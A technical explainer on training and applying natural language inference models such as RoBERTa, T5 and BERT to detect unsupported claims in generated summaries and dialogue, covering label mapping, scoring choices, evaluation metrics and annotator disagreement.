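# Training RoBERTa and T5 on natural language inference to detect hallucinations

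## Entailment models and the detection task

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as textual entailment, is the task of classifying the relationship between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. A model labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. Hallucination detection is a newer task. A language model produces a response, such as a summary or an answer, that should be based on a source, and a detector has to find the claims that the source does not support. Since 2019, researchers have built detectors from NLI models, using the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis.

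An example adapted from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows the three labels. The premise is "The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019."

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| An Ebola vaccine had US approval before 2020. | Entailment |
| The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2021. | Contradiction |
| Merck makes the first Ebola vaccine. | Neutral |

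Entailment is directional. A summary can leave out nearly all of an article and still follow from it, although the article does not follow from the summary. A detector therefore checks whether the article supports the summary rather than whether the two are paraphrases.

### Faithfulness and factuality

The Merck sentence is true, but the premise does not support it. It illustrates the difference between faithfulness and factuality, which people conflate in everyday talk of hallucination. A response is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if what it states is true. A response containing the Merck sentence is therefore unfaithful to the source, although it is factual on that point. Conversely, a response that copies a mistake from its source is faithful on that point but not factual.

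*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London that never gave the year of the election. The BBC's own one-sentence summary and one from a fine-tuned GPT model both correctly gave the year as 2016. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary. *TRUE* (2022), which compares twelve detection methods on eleven datasets, uses a stricter definition, under which any content that the source does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true. Its reason is that judgments of truth depend on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever makes them. That seems overstated for the date of an election, but the strict definition is practical for NLI models because their input contains only the source and the response, which is enough to judge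 only whether the source supports the response.

Papers use these terms loosely. *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, and "factual consistency" in a paper's title usually means faithfulness.

Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, like the 2021 approval date, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, like the Merck sentence. These types correspond to the contradiction and neutral labels, though that mapping may be too simple. Maynez and colleagues had earlier defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material from the source. One summary in their study described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. The article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty but did not confirm that he had held the office, so an NLI model could reasonably label this intrinsic hallucination neutral.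 *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reserves "extrinsic" for output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify, so the Merck sentence would be neither intrinsic nor extrinsic.

Maynez and colleagues found that machine-written summaries added unsupported information much more often than they contradicted the source. Their annotators marked 2,500 summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of the machine-written summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination and 17% to 20% an intrinsic one. The journalists' own summaries, the kind used to train the systems, included information absent from the article 73% of the time. The systems were small, single-purpose summarizers, so these rates don't show how often current models hallucinate. The mix still matters for detection, because a test for contradictions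 alone would have missed most of the hallucinations.

General-purpose chatbots now do much of this work, and the terminology has changed with them. In their survey, Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and faithfulness hallucinations, in which a response departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or its own reasoning. NLI-based detectors mostly address departures from context. In one of the survey's examples, a retrieved passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in mountain ranges.

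### Pretraining and fine-tuning

RoBERTa, from Facebook AI, and T5, from Google, both date from 2019 and start as general language models. In pretraining, developers hide parts of ordinary text and adjust the model's weights until it fills the gaps well, which requires no human labeling. For T5, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, hid 15% of the text in spans averaging three tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They trained the model on about a trillion tokens from C4, a collection of about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web pages.

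Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model's weights on labelled examples of a particular task. Models commonly called "NLI-pretrained" in work on detection were pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on entailment pairs, so the term is a little misleading and "NLI-trained" is more accurate. The next step is training on labelled hallucinations, but many detectors skip it.

Several T5 releases have similar names, and some had entailment data in their training from the start. Raffel and colleagues mixed supervised tasks into the pretraining of their final models at every size. A later release, T5v1.1, dropped those tasks, according to Hugging Face's *T5v1.1* documentation page and Google Research's documentation for its T5X library. By contrast, *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google fine-tuned Flan-T5 on some 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions.

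| Checkpoint | Training before release | Entailment datasets included |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Plain text | None |
| T5, original release (Small to 11B) | C4 mixed with supervised tasks | MNLI, QNLI, RTE, CB |
| T5 v1.1 | C4 only | None |
| Flan-T5 | An adapted T5, then instruction tasks | ANLI and RTE; very probably also MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and CB |

Flan-T5 was very probably trained on these NLI datasets. Its training mixture includes an earlier one, Flan 2021, and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) lists all of these datasets in Flan 2021. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), which used a sample of the FLAN collection for training, also lists MNLI, QNLI and CB among the datasets in its sample. Exposure may have been fairly light, since Wei and colleagues capped every dataset at 30,000 examples. For their own entailment tests, they trained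 a model without any NLI datasets. Flan-T5 had no such exclusion, so its score on ANLI or RTE does not show how well it handles an unfamiliar task.

These histories affect what an experiment can establish. *TRUE* reports a detector made by fine-tuning T5-11B on ANLI. The name "11B" comes from the original T5 release (the largest v1.1 model is called "xxl"), so the model had very likely already been trained on MNLI. T5 v1.1 and RoBERTa are better starting points for isolating the effect of one entailment dataset. The earlier exposure may well help if the goal is just a good detector. Longpre and colleagues found that Flan-T5 learned new tasks faster than T5 and reached higher accuracy, including on two entailment datasets outside its training mixture.

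### Two ways to produce a label

RoBERTa is an encoder, a stack of layers that turns a text into vectors, with each vector drawing on the words to both its left and its right. DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model, belongs to the same family. To use an encoder for NLI, researchers join premise and hypothesis into one sequence, take a single vector that stands for the pair, and feed it to a small added layer with three outputs, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$. A softmax function turns these into probabilities:

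$$p(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Outputs of 2, 1 and −1, for example, give a probability of 0.71 for entailment. Detectors use this probability, the entailment score, to measure support. The added layer starts with random weights, so a pretrained RoBERTa produces no meaningful label until it is fine-tuned on labelled pairs.

T5 also has an encoder, but it adds a decoder that writes the answer word by word. Raffel and colleagues cast every task in this text-to-text form. For MNLI, the input is the task name, then the premise ("I hate pigeons") and the hypothesis ("My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity"), each preceded by a tag. The correct output for this pair is the word "entailment". Comparing the probability of that word with those of the other two label words gives a score.

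Because T5 generates its label as text, there is a small risk that it will output a word that isn't one of the labels. Wei and colleagues describe a related problem in models that answer in free text, where probability can spread over many ways of saying yes, lowering the probability of each. They addressed it by listing the permitted answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning on three fixed label words should largely prevent both problems.

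Model size probably matters more than the form of the output. Raffel and colleagues note that an encoder-decoder has about twice the parameters of an encoder-only model that needs similar computation. On the part of the MNLI test set whose genres match the training data, their T5 with 220 million parameters reached 87.1% accuracy, the 770-million version 89.9% and the 11-billion version 92.2%. The 11-billion version scored only about five points higher than the 220-million version with fifty times the parameters, which helps explain why smaller models remained attractive for checking large volumes of text.

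### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy is misleading when supported and unsupported claims are unequal in number. If the source supports 90 of 100 claims, a detector that passes every claim is 90% accurate but catches no hallucinations. A detector that catches most of the hallucinations can score lower if it also flags enough supported claims by mistake.

| | Supported claims passed (of 90) | Unsupported claims flagged (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
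|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Working detector | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of a detector's success rates on supported and unsupported responses. For the working detector these are 72/90 and 8/10, both 80%. For the detector that passes everything they are 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as guessing. Real test sets can be about as lopsided as this invented example. The share of consistent responses in the *TRUE* datasets ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%, so the plain accuracy of a detector that always answered "supported" would vary just as widely.

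Both measures depend on a threshold, the score below which the detector flags a claim. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of supported claims wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half.

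ROC AUC and balanced accuracy can differ on the same scores. Suppose a model gives three supported claims scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a supported claim with an unsupported one, and the supported claim scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Balanced accuracy is only 58% with a threshold of 0.5, but rises to 83% with a threshold of 0.65. A high ROC AUC therefore shows that the scores rank the claims well, but not that the threshold a detector needs to classify them is well chosen.

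### The supply of labelled data

Around 2020, a practical reason to try NLI models on this problem was that they could be trained on plentiful labelled entailment pairs, whereas labelled hallucinations were scarce. The five summarization datasets in *TRUE* hold between 235 and 2,500 examples each. Such labels take a lot of work because an annotator has to read a whole article to judge one summary. Maynez and colleagues also trained their annotators, ran two pilot rounds and collected three judgments for every summary. Larger fact-checking datasets existed, but they mostly contained claims that people had written or edited, so their errors need not resemble a model's. Among entailment datasets, SNLI has 550,000 examples according to *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of language-understanding tasks. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) puts MNLI at about 413,000, and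 *Ling-CL* (2023) counts 162,000 in ANLI's training set.

Early results were encouraging. Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on MNLI and scored each summary by the probability that its article entailed it. The model was trained without any hallucination labels, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.431 with human judgments of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.197 for the best score based on overlap with a reference summary and 0.044 for a method that generated questions and compared answers. When Maynez and colleagues used the entailment score to choose among the outputs of four summarizers, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single summarizer.

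A correlation of 0.431 is only moderate, however, and the two tasks do not match exactly. MNLI pairs one sentence with another, whereas a news article has many sentences. A summary that only copies the article's opening line will always count as entailed, even if it is a poor summary. For dialogue, *TRUE* gives the example of a chatbot that says it has never heard of stamps and then correctly explains what philately means. Human annotators ignore the remark about stamps because it makes no factual claim about the source, but an NLI model has to classify the whole response and is liable to mark it as unsupported.

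## Translating entailment labels into a hallucination verdict

An NLI model outputs one of three labels, but a hallucination detector has to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the source supports a claim. Entailment means yes and contradiction means no. The neutral label is the hardest to translate into a verdict, partly because the word "neutral" suggests that nothing is wrong with the claim.

A faithfulness detector has to treat neutral as unsupported, because the label means that the source neither entails nor contradicts the claim. *TRUE* follows this rule when it converts older datasets to two labels. In FEVER and VitaminC, two fact-checking datasets built from Wikipedia, it gives claims with insufficient evidence the same label as refuted claims.

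### Dropping the neutral label

It is easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.10 for entailment, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. A developer who wants a two-way answer might discard neutral and rescale the other two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.05} = 0.67$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now passes a claim that the model had put at 85% likely to be neutral.

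The sample code for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, an NLI-trained model with millions of downloads a month, also discards the neutral score, but it does so to sort texts by topic. The text ("one day I will see the world") is the premise, and each candidate topic becomes a hypothesis, such as "This example is travel." Texts rarely state their own topic, so neutral may well be the most likely label for every candidate, but comparing entailment with contradiction can still show which topic fits best. In a hallucination detector, the neutral score is the most important evidence, and the same code would discard it.

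Raising the threshold doesn't repair the damage. In terms of the model's raw outputs, the rescaled score is

$$\frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_C}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_E - z_C)}}$$

and $z_N$ does not appear in it. A claim with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 also scores 0.67, as does one with 0.66, 0.01 and 0.33. The model is nearly certain that the source leaves the former open and thinks the latter is probably entailed, but no threshold can separate them.

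### Choosing a score

Developers can turn the three probabilities into a score in several other ways. The table compares them on five invented claims.

| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment minus contradiction | Rescaled without neutral | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.98 | Entailment |
| Added detail | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 | Neutral |
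| Clear conflict | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | −0.86 | 0.04 | Contradiction |
| Entailed or contradicted | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.56 | Entailment |
| Entailed or neutral | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.96 | Neutral |

The entailment probability alone is the score that best fits the strict definition of faithfulness. It equals 1 minus the sum of the neutral and contradiction probabilities, so it penalizes unsupported additions and contradictions equally. Maynez and colleagues used this score, and *TRUE* uses it for its own NLI model.

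Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability gives partial credit for neutral. The three probabilities sum to 1, so $E - C$ equals $2E + N - 1$, and probability on neutral counts half as much as probability on entailment. In the last two rows, entailment alone gives the two claims similar scores, whereas subtraction scores the possible addition far above the possible contradiction. A newsroom may want this if it regards a contradicted fact as worse than an unsourced one, but the threshold must be well above zero, or the added detail in the second row will pass. SummaC, which scores summaries sentence by sentence, tests several such combinations.

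Using only the top label discards the model's confidence. Entailment can be the top label at 0.40, with the other two labels at 0.35 and 0.25, even though the model then assigns a 60% probability to the source not supporting the claim. The three-way label is more useful after the verdict, when someone has to repair the text. An editor can correct a contradicted claim from the source, but has to delete a neutral one or find another source for it.

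### Naming the type of hallucination

In *NLI to the Rescue* (2023), Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya mapped contradiction to intrinsic hallucination, neutral to extrinsic hallucination and entailment to no hallucination. Their main model was a publicly available RoBERTa-large already fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. It took a whole article as the premise and its summary as the hypothesis.

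The reported results on XSumFaith, the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, cover only a two-way verdict that merges the two types of hallucination. RoBERTa-large reached a balanced accuracy of 77.0% without training on any hallucination labels. The best of four earlier detectors, which generates questions and compares answers, reached 65.0%.

The three-way result comes from XSumFaith++, an enlarged version that Badathala and colleagues made. The same model had an F1 score of 0.75 on it, which rose to 0.81 after further training on the new dataset. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.) A smaller DeBERTa model's score rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

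These figures probably overstate how well the mapping works. XSumFaith contained few intrinsic hallucinations, so Badathala and colleagues created more by replacing a name in a summary with another name from the article. In a summary about a basketball game between Great Britain and Greece, for instance, they replaced Great Britain with Turkey. These swaps account for 4,990 of the 7,527 intrinsic examples, and they contradict the article by design. They don't test the doubtful cases, which are summaries that misuse material from the article without contradicting it, like the one that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor.

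A single label also can't describe a summary that both contradicts the article and adds details the article doesn't confirm. One summary mentioned a bronze sculpture of a Hindu temple, which conflicted with the article, and an Indian museum, which the article did not confirm. Badathala and colleagues found summaries like this one when they examined cases where the fine-tuned model had confused the two types of error. The confusion doesn't affect the verdict, since both labels mean "unsupported", so the mapping is safer for detecting hallucinations than for sorting them by type.

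### What neutral contains

In conversation, the neutral label covers much more than invented facts. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, divided it into three categories. Their benchmark, BEGIN, contains 8,113 responses from GPT-2 and T5 models they had fine-tuned to chat about a sentence from Wikipedia. The percentages below are from BEGIN's development set.

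| BEGIN label | NLI label | Share | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | 33.6% | Bob Ross was an American painter and television host | Ross was an American painter and television host |
| Hallucination | Neutral | 32.2% | Tucson is the 68th-largest US television market | Tucson is one of the most visited US cities |
| Generic | Neutral | 27.5% | A ski is a strip of material for gliding over snow | You might like skiing in the winter |
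| Off-topic | Neutral | 6.1% | Toyota leads the world in sales of hybrid vehicles | Manufactured fibers began with rayon in the 1890s |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | 0.6% | Most law schools offer a three-year program | Most law schools offer only a ten-year program |

About two thirds of the responses are neutral in NLI terms. Only 0.6% are labeled as contradictions, partly because of the labeling procedure. Dziri and colleagues turned the annotators' ratings into labels with a series of tests and stopped at the first that applied. They tested for hallucination, meaning any unsupported information, before they tested for contradiction. Taken literally, this rule labels most contradictory responses as hallucinations, so 0.6% is probably too low. The systems were also small by today's standards, and current chatbots may produce a different mix.

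The simple rule needs an exception for responses like the skiing one, which makes no claim that could be checked against its source. Calling it a hallucination would be harsh, even though the source doesn't entail it. The Tucson and rayon responses do make claims that their sources don't support, and a detector should flag them.

Dziri and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, on artificial examples of their five response categories, and on both. All three versions confused entailment with hallucination more than with generic or off-topic responses. Given the source "Early skiers used one long pole or spear", all three accepted a response saying that early skiers were the first to use one. Nearly every word of that response is in the source, but nothing in the source supports the claim that they were first. An ordinary three-way evaluation hides this weakness because it groups subtle additions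 with off-topic remarks, which a model can more easily tell from supported claims.

### Plausible inferences

NLI research has traditionally defined "entailment" more loosely than "the source supports this", the meaning assumed so far. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) notes that language researchers have rarely, if ever, tested systems against that standard. It quotes Dagan and colleagues' 2006 working definition, under which a text p entails a hypothesis h if "a human reading p would infer that h is most likely true", assuming the reader has common background knowledge.

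Researchers disagreed from the start about how strictly to define entailment. Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise limits on how much world knowledge could enter an inference. Manning replied that annotation should come naturally to untrained people, because the aim was to model the inferences people make in practice. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the field has clearly moved toward Manning's position, and SNLI and MNLI both rely more on annotators' natural judgments than on detailed guidelines.

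Neither textual entailment nor strict faithfulness depends on whether the source itself is true. But an NLI annotator may use outside knowledge to get from the premise to the hypothesis, and strict faithfulness allows much less of this. *TRUE* is therefore only partly right to describe its source-only definition of consistency as matching the strictness of textual entailment.

Judging entailment requires some background knowledge. In one pair from an early entailment dataset, the premise mentions "Mayor Gavin Newsom" of San Francisco, and the hypothesis says Newsom is a politician there. The premise never uses the word "politician", but no sensible fact-checker would object. The inference depends on what "mayor" means, which a reader must also know to understand the premise.

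Other inferences are only likely. An SNLI premise describes a woman sitting on a bench and wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, so that became the official label. But she could be listening to a podcast, or to nothing. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 new annotators to label the pair, and 93 chose neutral.

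The new annotators had instructions to choose entailment only for statements that were "definitely correct", which is closer to strict faithfulness than "most likely true". Even so, they drew on common knowledge. In one MNLI pair, a man sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that Adrin is preparing to fire. The old label was neutral, but 94 of 100 annotators chose entailment. A strict checker might object that people also cock pistols to threaten someone.

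For detection, an official label like the one on the headphones pair is more worrying. A model trained on many such labels will tend to accept likely additions, which language models are good at producing. If a summary of a police report states that a driver who left a bar had been drinking, the detector should flag the claim unless it is in the report, however natural the inference.

### Partly supported sentences

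An NLI model gives one label to the whole hypothesis. A source entails a sentence only if it supports every part of that sentence, so a sentence with nine supported details and one invented detail should not count as entailed. The BEGIN annotators applied the same principle, judging whether the source supported all the information in a response.

Models apply entailment less strictly than the logic requires, and can miss one wrong detail in an otherwise correct text. In one dialogue from *TRUE*, the source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word that Georges Herpin coined. The response correctly names Herpin but calls "philately" itself the French word he coined, and the three best detection methods all misclassified it. Of the 180 difficult examples that the researchers examined by hand, 21 contained subtle errors like this. Badathala and colleagues saw the same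 pattern in their summaries. One summary named the first two competitors correctly but put Jamie Hughes where the article had Corrine Hammond, and their RoBERTa-large labelled the summary hallucination-free.

A sentence with nine correct details and one wrong one is difficult for users as well as for the model. Even if the detector correctly flags the sentence, the verdict doesn't show which detail is wrong, so the reader may discard the correct details too.

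### Opinions and small talk

*TRUE* gives two examples of a correct statement with a personal remark attached. One is the chatbot that claimed never to have heard of stamps. The other is a response that accurately reports that cognitive behavioral therapy and a gradual increase in exercise can help in some cases, then adds "so I'm going to try that for now". Two NLI-based detectors marked this second response as inconsistent, probably because of the added remark.

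Personal statements affected 10 of the 62 dialogue responses in the manual analysis. The researchers chose examples that at least one of the three best methods got wrong, so the rate in ordinary dialogue could be quite different.

Researchers disagree about how to label these cases. *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat from its definition of factual information, so a personal remark cannot make a response inconsistent. Dziri and colleagues count personal opinions and experiences as hallucinations because the source cannot verify them. They accept that such remarks may be fine between people, but not from a system meant to pass on information from a document.

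The two policies conflict in *TRUE*, which includes BEGIN among its datasets and treats everything outside BEGIN's entailment class as inconsistent. Under the benchmark's own definition, a purely generic reply should not count against a system, but here it does. The effect may be modest, because Dziri and colleagues estimate that 78% of the generic responses may also contain hallucinated information, although their definition of it could include a harmless opinion. A detector that doesn't flag purely generic replies will still lose some points on this data.

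One remedy is to remove personal statements before running the NLI model, as *TRUE* suggests. DialFact, another of *TRUE*'s dialogue datasets, has a separate task for deciding whether a response contains anything verifiable. But removing personal statements could let checkable claims through untested, because people often present facts as opinions. One of BEGIN's examples of a personal statement is "I think Justin Trudeau won the elections in 2015", where it would be better to strip off "I think" and test the rest. The filter would also skip false claims of experience. One BEGIN chatbot said that it had a lot of experience cheering for its team in the Olympics. No source could support that, and it is false of any chatbot, so an operator may want to block it even though it has nothing to do with the document.

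### The FACTOID objection

Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025) argue in *FACTOID* that a lack of entailment need not indicate hallucination, because the retrieved document may contain too little information or cover a different aspect of the topic. They propose "factual entailment", in which a model also marks the words that conflict with reality and names the type of error.

The paper's leading example is a generated sentence in which President Barack Obama declares that the US will not deploy troops in Ukraine. The retrieved document attributes a similar statement to Joe Biden. In the paper's diagram, a standard NLI model appears to give neutral a probability of 0.99, and entailment and contradiction 0.001 each. Elsewhere, the paper describes the standard label as "supportive", which would be a real failure. But if the diagram is right, the ordinary rule of treating neutral as unsupported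 correctly flags the sentence. Discarding neutral would have turned the same output into a score of 0.50.

One reply to Rawte and colleagues is that their objection concerns factuality more than faithfulness. This reply works when a response is supposed to be based on a particular document, such as a summary or an answer drawn from a company's manual. Flagging a claim that is not in the manual is correct even if the claim is true.

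That reply does not apply to their own setting, where the language model answers a prompt first and the system searches the web for documents afterwards. The response was not meant to be based on those documents, so it can't be unfaithful to them. A neutral label may then mean only that the search found the wrong page, and "not verified" would be more accurate than "hallucination". The generic responses in BEGIN are another exception, and they occur even when the source is fixed.

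The experiments do little to settle the argument. The average score across four error types was 0.32 for traditional entailment and 0.665 for factual entailment, with the largest gap on errors of time (0.12 against 0.59). But Rawte and colleagues built their dataset by replacing names, places, dates and numbers, and used it to train their own model, so one would expect that model to outperform a general NLI model. The altered sentences are also meant to contradict the originals, so success on them doesn't show that a system can recognise a harmless neutral claim.

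### When annotators disagree

All these rules assume that each claim has a correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that assumption by taking 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asking 50 people to rate, on a sliding scale, how likely each hypothesis was to be true given its premise. After they removed unreliable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks to each pair's ratings, then checked how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. For most pairs the two did equally well, but where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. On those pairs, readers seem to fall into distinct groups, and an average rating may not describe any of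 them.

Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. When a second group of 100 people labelled a sample, their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MNLI pairs.

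Models of the time, including RoBERTa, were about 90% accurate on the pairs people agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least. Their probabilities also did not reflect how readers were split. On the MNLI pairs, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the distribution of human labels, where 0 is a perfect match. RoBERTa-large's distance was 0.311, slightly worse than giving every label an equal probability (0.302), while the second group of people had a distance of 0.070. An entailment score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of all readers would accept the claim.

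Detection needs only two classes, supported and unsupported, so some disagreements over entailment labels don't affect the verdict. In one pair, the premise is that a group of men at a bar find a tall blonde woman a real attraction, and the hypothesis is that they didn't appreciate her figure. The new annotators split 56 to 44 between contradiction and neutral, but both labels mean "unsupported". In another pair, the premise is that a person glides through the air with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so they disagree about whether the hypothesis is supported.

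Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studies sentences in which the reader supplies a missing action, as when "began the book" means "began reading the book". Annotators disagreed about these too, but typically only one label was correct. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Recording every annotator's label would preserve these errors.

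Whether a borderline claim can have one gold label therefore depends on why people disagree. A clear standard would settle many cases. If annotators must ask whether the source leaves room for the claim to be false, the headphones example becomes unsupported, and the parachute example probably does too. But a standard cannot resolve cases where the source itself is unclear. One BEGIN document says only that "he" directed pediatric neurosurgery at Johns Hopkins, and the response is about a doctor named Oppenheimer. An annotator cannot tell whether the response adds a detail about the right man or discusses the wrong one. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting such ambiguity in NLI rather than only recording the disagreement. Ambiguous claims are good candidates for human review in a working detector, since a reviewer may be able to find out who "he" was from the full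 document.

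## Applying an NLI model without adaptation

The easiest way to build a detector is to take an NLI model without further training, give it the source and the response, and use the entailment score. This is also the baseline to run first, because further training is only worth the effort if it does better. Three groups of researchers tried this method on news summaries in 2019 and 2020 and came to different conclusions. Their models are now old, but the weaknesses that explain many of the failures still appear in tests from 2025 and 2026.

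### Five models as rerankers

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Crowdworkers checked 100 summaries from each of three systems and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them, respectively. Many of the errors came from wrongly combining parts of the source article. For example, one article reported that Prince George might soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth, but the summary described the prince as giving birth.

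Falke and colleagues tested whether an NLI model could pick a correct summary out of several candidates. They scored a summary $S$ with $n$ sentences against a document $D$ as follows:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

$N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that the source sentence $d$ entails the summary sentence $s_j$. Suppose an article has three sentences and a summary has two. If the first summary sentence gets 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 against the three source sentences, its score is the highest of these, 0.9. If the second gets 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, its score is 0.4. The summary's score is the mean of the two, 0.65.

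Taking the maximum assumes that a single source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence. The average is harder to justify, because Falke and colleagues counted a summary as incorrect if even one of its sentences was incorrect, and three well-supported sentences can keep the average high when a fourth is invented.

They collected labels for five candidate summaries of each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect model could always have ranked a correct one first. The table shows how five NLI models did on these articles and on a simpler test with pairs of sentences.

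| Ranked by | NLI training data | Incorrect summary in first place | Wrong sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own order | – | 42.1% | – |
| Chance | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention (DA) | SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders (SSE) | MNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
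| People | – | – | 16.1% |

Only BERT helped much. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 articles and did the reverse for 10. ESIM improved the choice for 23 articles and worsened it for 20, and two other models did worse than leaving the summaries in their original order. NLI accuracy predicted these results poorly. SSE was more accurate than InferSent on MNLI (73.7% against 70.3%) but worse at choosing summaries.

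Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. They did not have the BERT model available for this test. ESIM replaced a correct summary with an incorrect one for 14 articles and did the reverse for 11, so the rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the earlier gain. The larger pool may also have hurt, since it gave ESIM more chances to score a false summary highly.

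### The Fraser house

Falke and colleagues added the sentence test because whole summaries differ in many ways at once. They took 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content, and counted how often a model scored the incorrect one at least as high as the correct one. ESIM made the fewest mistakes of the models, but still twice as many as people.

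In one example, the source sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife opened for inspection a day after his sudden death. The correct summary sentence states that the home was built for the couple, while the incorrect one reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing".

| Model | Entailment score, correct sentence | Entailment score, incorrect sentence |
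|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| SSE | 54% | 99% |
| DA | 86% | 96% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

BERT ranks this pair correctly, but a detector usually has only one of the two sentences to judge. To flag the false one, it would need a threshold above 0.96, which would probably reject many true claims elsewhere. The false sentence can be produced just by deleting words from the middle of the source sentence.

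### Chance-level accuracy and a useful correlation

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and used it to classify each summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with its source article. The premise was the whole article and the hypothesis was the summary sentence. On 503 labelled examples from CNN/Daily Mail, the model's balanced accuracy was 51.4%, and a version trained on FEVER reached 52.1%. Both are close to guessing, and their F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.88 suggest that they labelled nearly every sentence consistent in a test set where most sentences were. FactCC, a detector the same researchers trained on artificially altered article sentences, reached 72.7%.

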